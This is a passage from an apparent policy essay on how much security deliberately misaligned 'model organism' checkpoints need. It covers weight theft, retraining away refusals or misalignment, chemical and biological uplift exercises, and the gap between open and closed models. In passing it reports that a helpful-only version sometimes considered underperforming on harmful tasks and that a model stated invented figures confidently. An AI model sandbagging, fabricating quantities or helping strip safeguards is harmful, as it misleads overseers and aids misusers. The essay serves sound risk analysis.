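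Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. It isn't certain that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these kinds, but it treats the model as if it can. It concludes that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists needed to make new ones, though this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. On hacking, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's warning that Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards.

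This worry varies between models from the same company. Anthropic thinks its less capable Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. A misaligned Sonnet 5 would therefore be less worth stealing than a misaligned Mythos 5, even if both had received the same misalignment training.

Mythos 5 was tested in several exercises with experts. In one, teams of a biologist and an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists produced better plans than any of the three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a chemical weapons exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. The exercises were small and run for the company that makes the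 model, and participants produced plans rather than working results. The exercises therefore can't show whether the model would have helped the novices in Hong's trial to finish.

In the chemistry exercises, Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, proposed overly optimistic plans at first, and stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. The participants generally used a helpful-only version, so a thief would have to check even the more obedient model's answers. The model also gave more help to people who knew more, which makes theft more worrying because the groups most capable of stealing the weights are likely to have their own experts.

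### The helpful-only model in the same building

Anthropic writes that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe that such states are currently prioritizing this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

The warning isn't about model organisms, and the same thief would have more useful models to steal. Anthropic ran the crop exercise on the final Mythos 5, but it ran the chemical weapons exercise on an earlier helpful-only version. It expected that version to be about as capable as the final model, although it didn't compare the two directly. The helpful-only version occasionally considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, but it would still be the obvious choice for a misuser. The production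 model would probably come next, because the thief could remove its refusals. A misaligned version would be much less useful than either unless its training had also given it some special skill.

A misaligned model organism adds almost nothing to the risk of theft if it sits behind the same security as the production model and the helpful-only version, but it adds a lot if it is easier to reach. Suppose a laboratory guards its production weights closely but lets a research team copy a misaligned version to less secure machines. A thief could then get nearly all of the frontier model's knowledge from those machines and try to train the misalignment away. A helpful-only version stored there would be an even bigger problem.

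Theft also matters because it gives the thief a closed model's capabilities before open models catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. An open model might do the same job as the stolen one within half a year or so, but that is long enough for a serious attack.

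### Publishing organisms and protecting them

Publishing model organisms like those in AuditBench added little, because misusers could already download the model they were built from. The Anthropic team's 2023 condition that nobody release model organisms publicly therefore matters little for them. It makes much more sense for an organism built on an unreleased model.

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists several ways to limit harm from open models in general. A developer can release a model in stages, check who is asking for it, or keep the weights private. Withdrawing a download can slow a model's spread but can't recall existing copies. AISI also calls it crucial to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm. Testing an organism this way would be better than testing it as published, because a misuser may retrain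 it first.

Another option is to choose a base model that knows little about dangerous subjects. AISI and its collaborators found that removing harmful material from the pretraining data made a model much harder to retrain for harm than later defences did, without significantly reducing its other abilities. Researchers who build a model organism on such a base could share it with less worry, since removing its refusals would expose little dangerous knowledge. However, AISI says filtering enormous collections of text remains difficult, and researchers who want to study misalignment in a frontier model can't simply use a different one.

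The debate over whether open models help defenders more than attackers only partly applies to deliberately misaligned ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, believes open systems can stop far more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals and that companies shouldn't publish dangerous abilities. Defenders wouldn't use a model trained to be malicious, so the case for publishing a model organism has to rest on its research value. For a small organism, that value can be considerable, and publishing it enables almost no misuse.

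### How much protection a checkpoint needs

There are two arguments that misaligned checkpoints add little to misuse. The first is that open models already offer much of the same help without the hostility and false answers. This is convincing for misaligned models built on open models. For misaligned frontier models it depends on the task, since open models are about level with frontier models on science questions but far behind at writing exploits. The second argument is that a thief who can reach a misaligned frontier checkpoint can probably reach a better one. This holds only if the laboratory protects the misaligned checkpoint as well as it protects its others.

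Those who want the same protection for model organisms as for helpful-only models can reply that the damage from misalignment training is hard to predict and sometimes slight. A thief may also be able to repair some of it, and nobody can undo a theft. To justify weaker security, the laboratory would therefore need evidence that retraining couldn't restore the dangerous abilities, in addition to tests of the checkpoint as it stands. For a frontier model, collecting that evidence could easily cost more than storing the checkpoint with the production weights.

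The second position seems right for model organisms built on unreleased frontier models, but it would be excessive for most others. A single rule for all misaligned models would either restrict a half-billion-parameter Qwen unnecessarily or leave a misaligned Mythos 5 under-protected. The underlying model's capability relative to what people can already download is a better guide to how much security a checkpoint needs than how malicious the checkpoint sounds.

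A checkpoint can also add less as open models improve. Once open models match the model that an organism came from, the laboratory could publish the organism for other researchers at little risk. At the recent pace, open models would catch up in hacking in about half a year. But AISI cautions that the recent gap doesn't predict whether they will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The laboratory would have to check each ability that worried it, because it couldn't infer from matching hacking scores that open models had caught up in biology.
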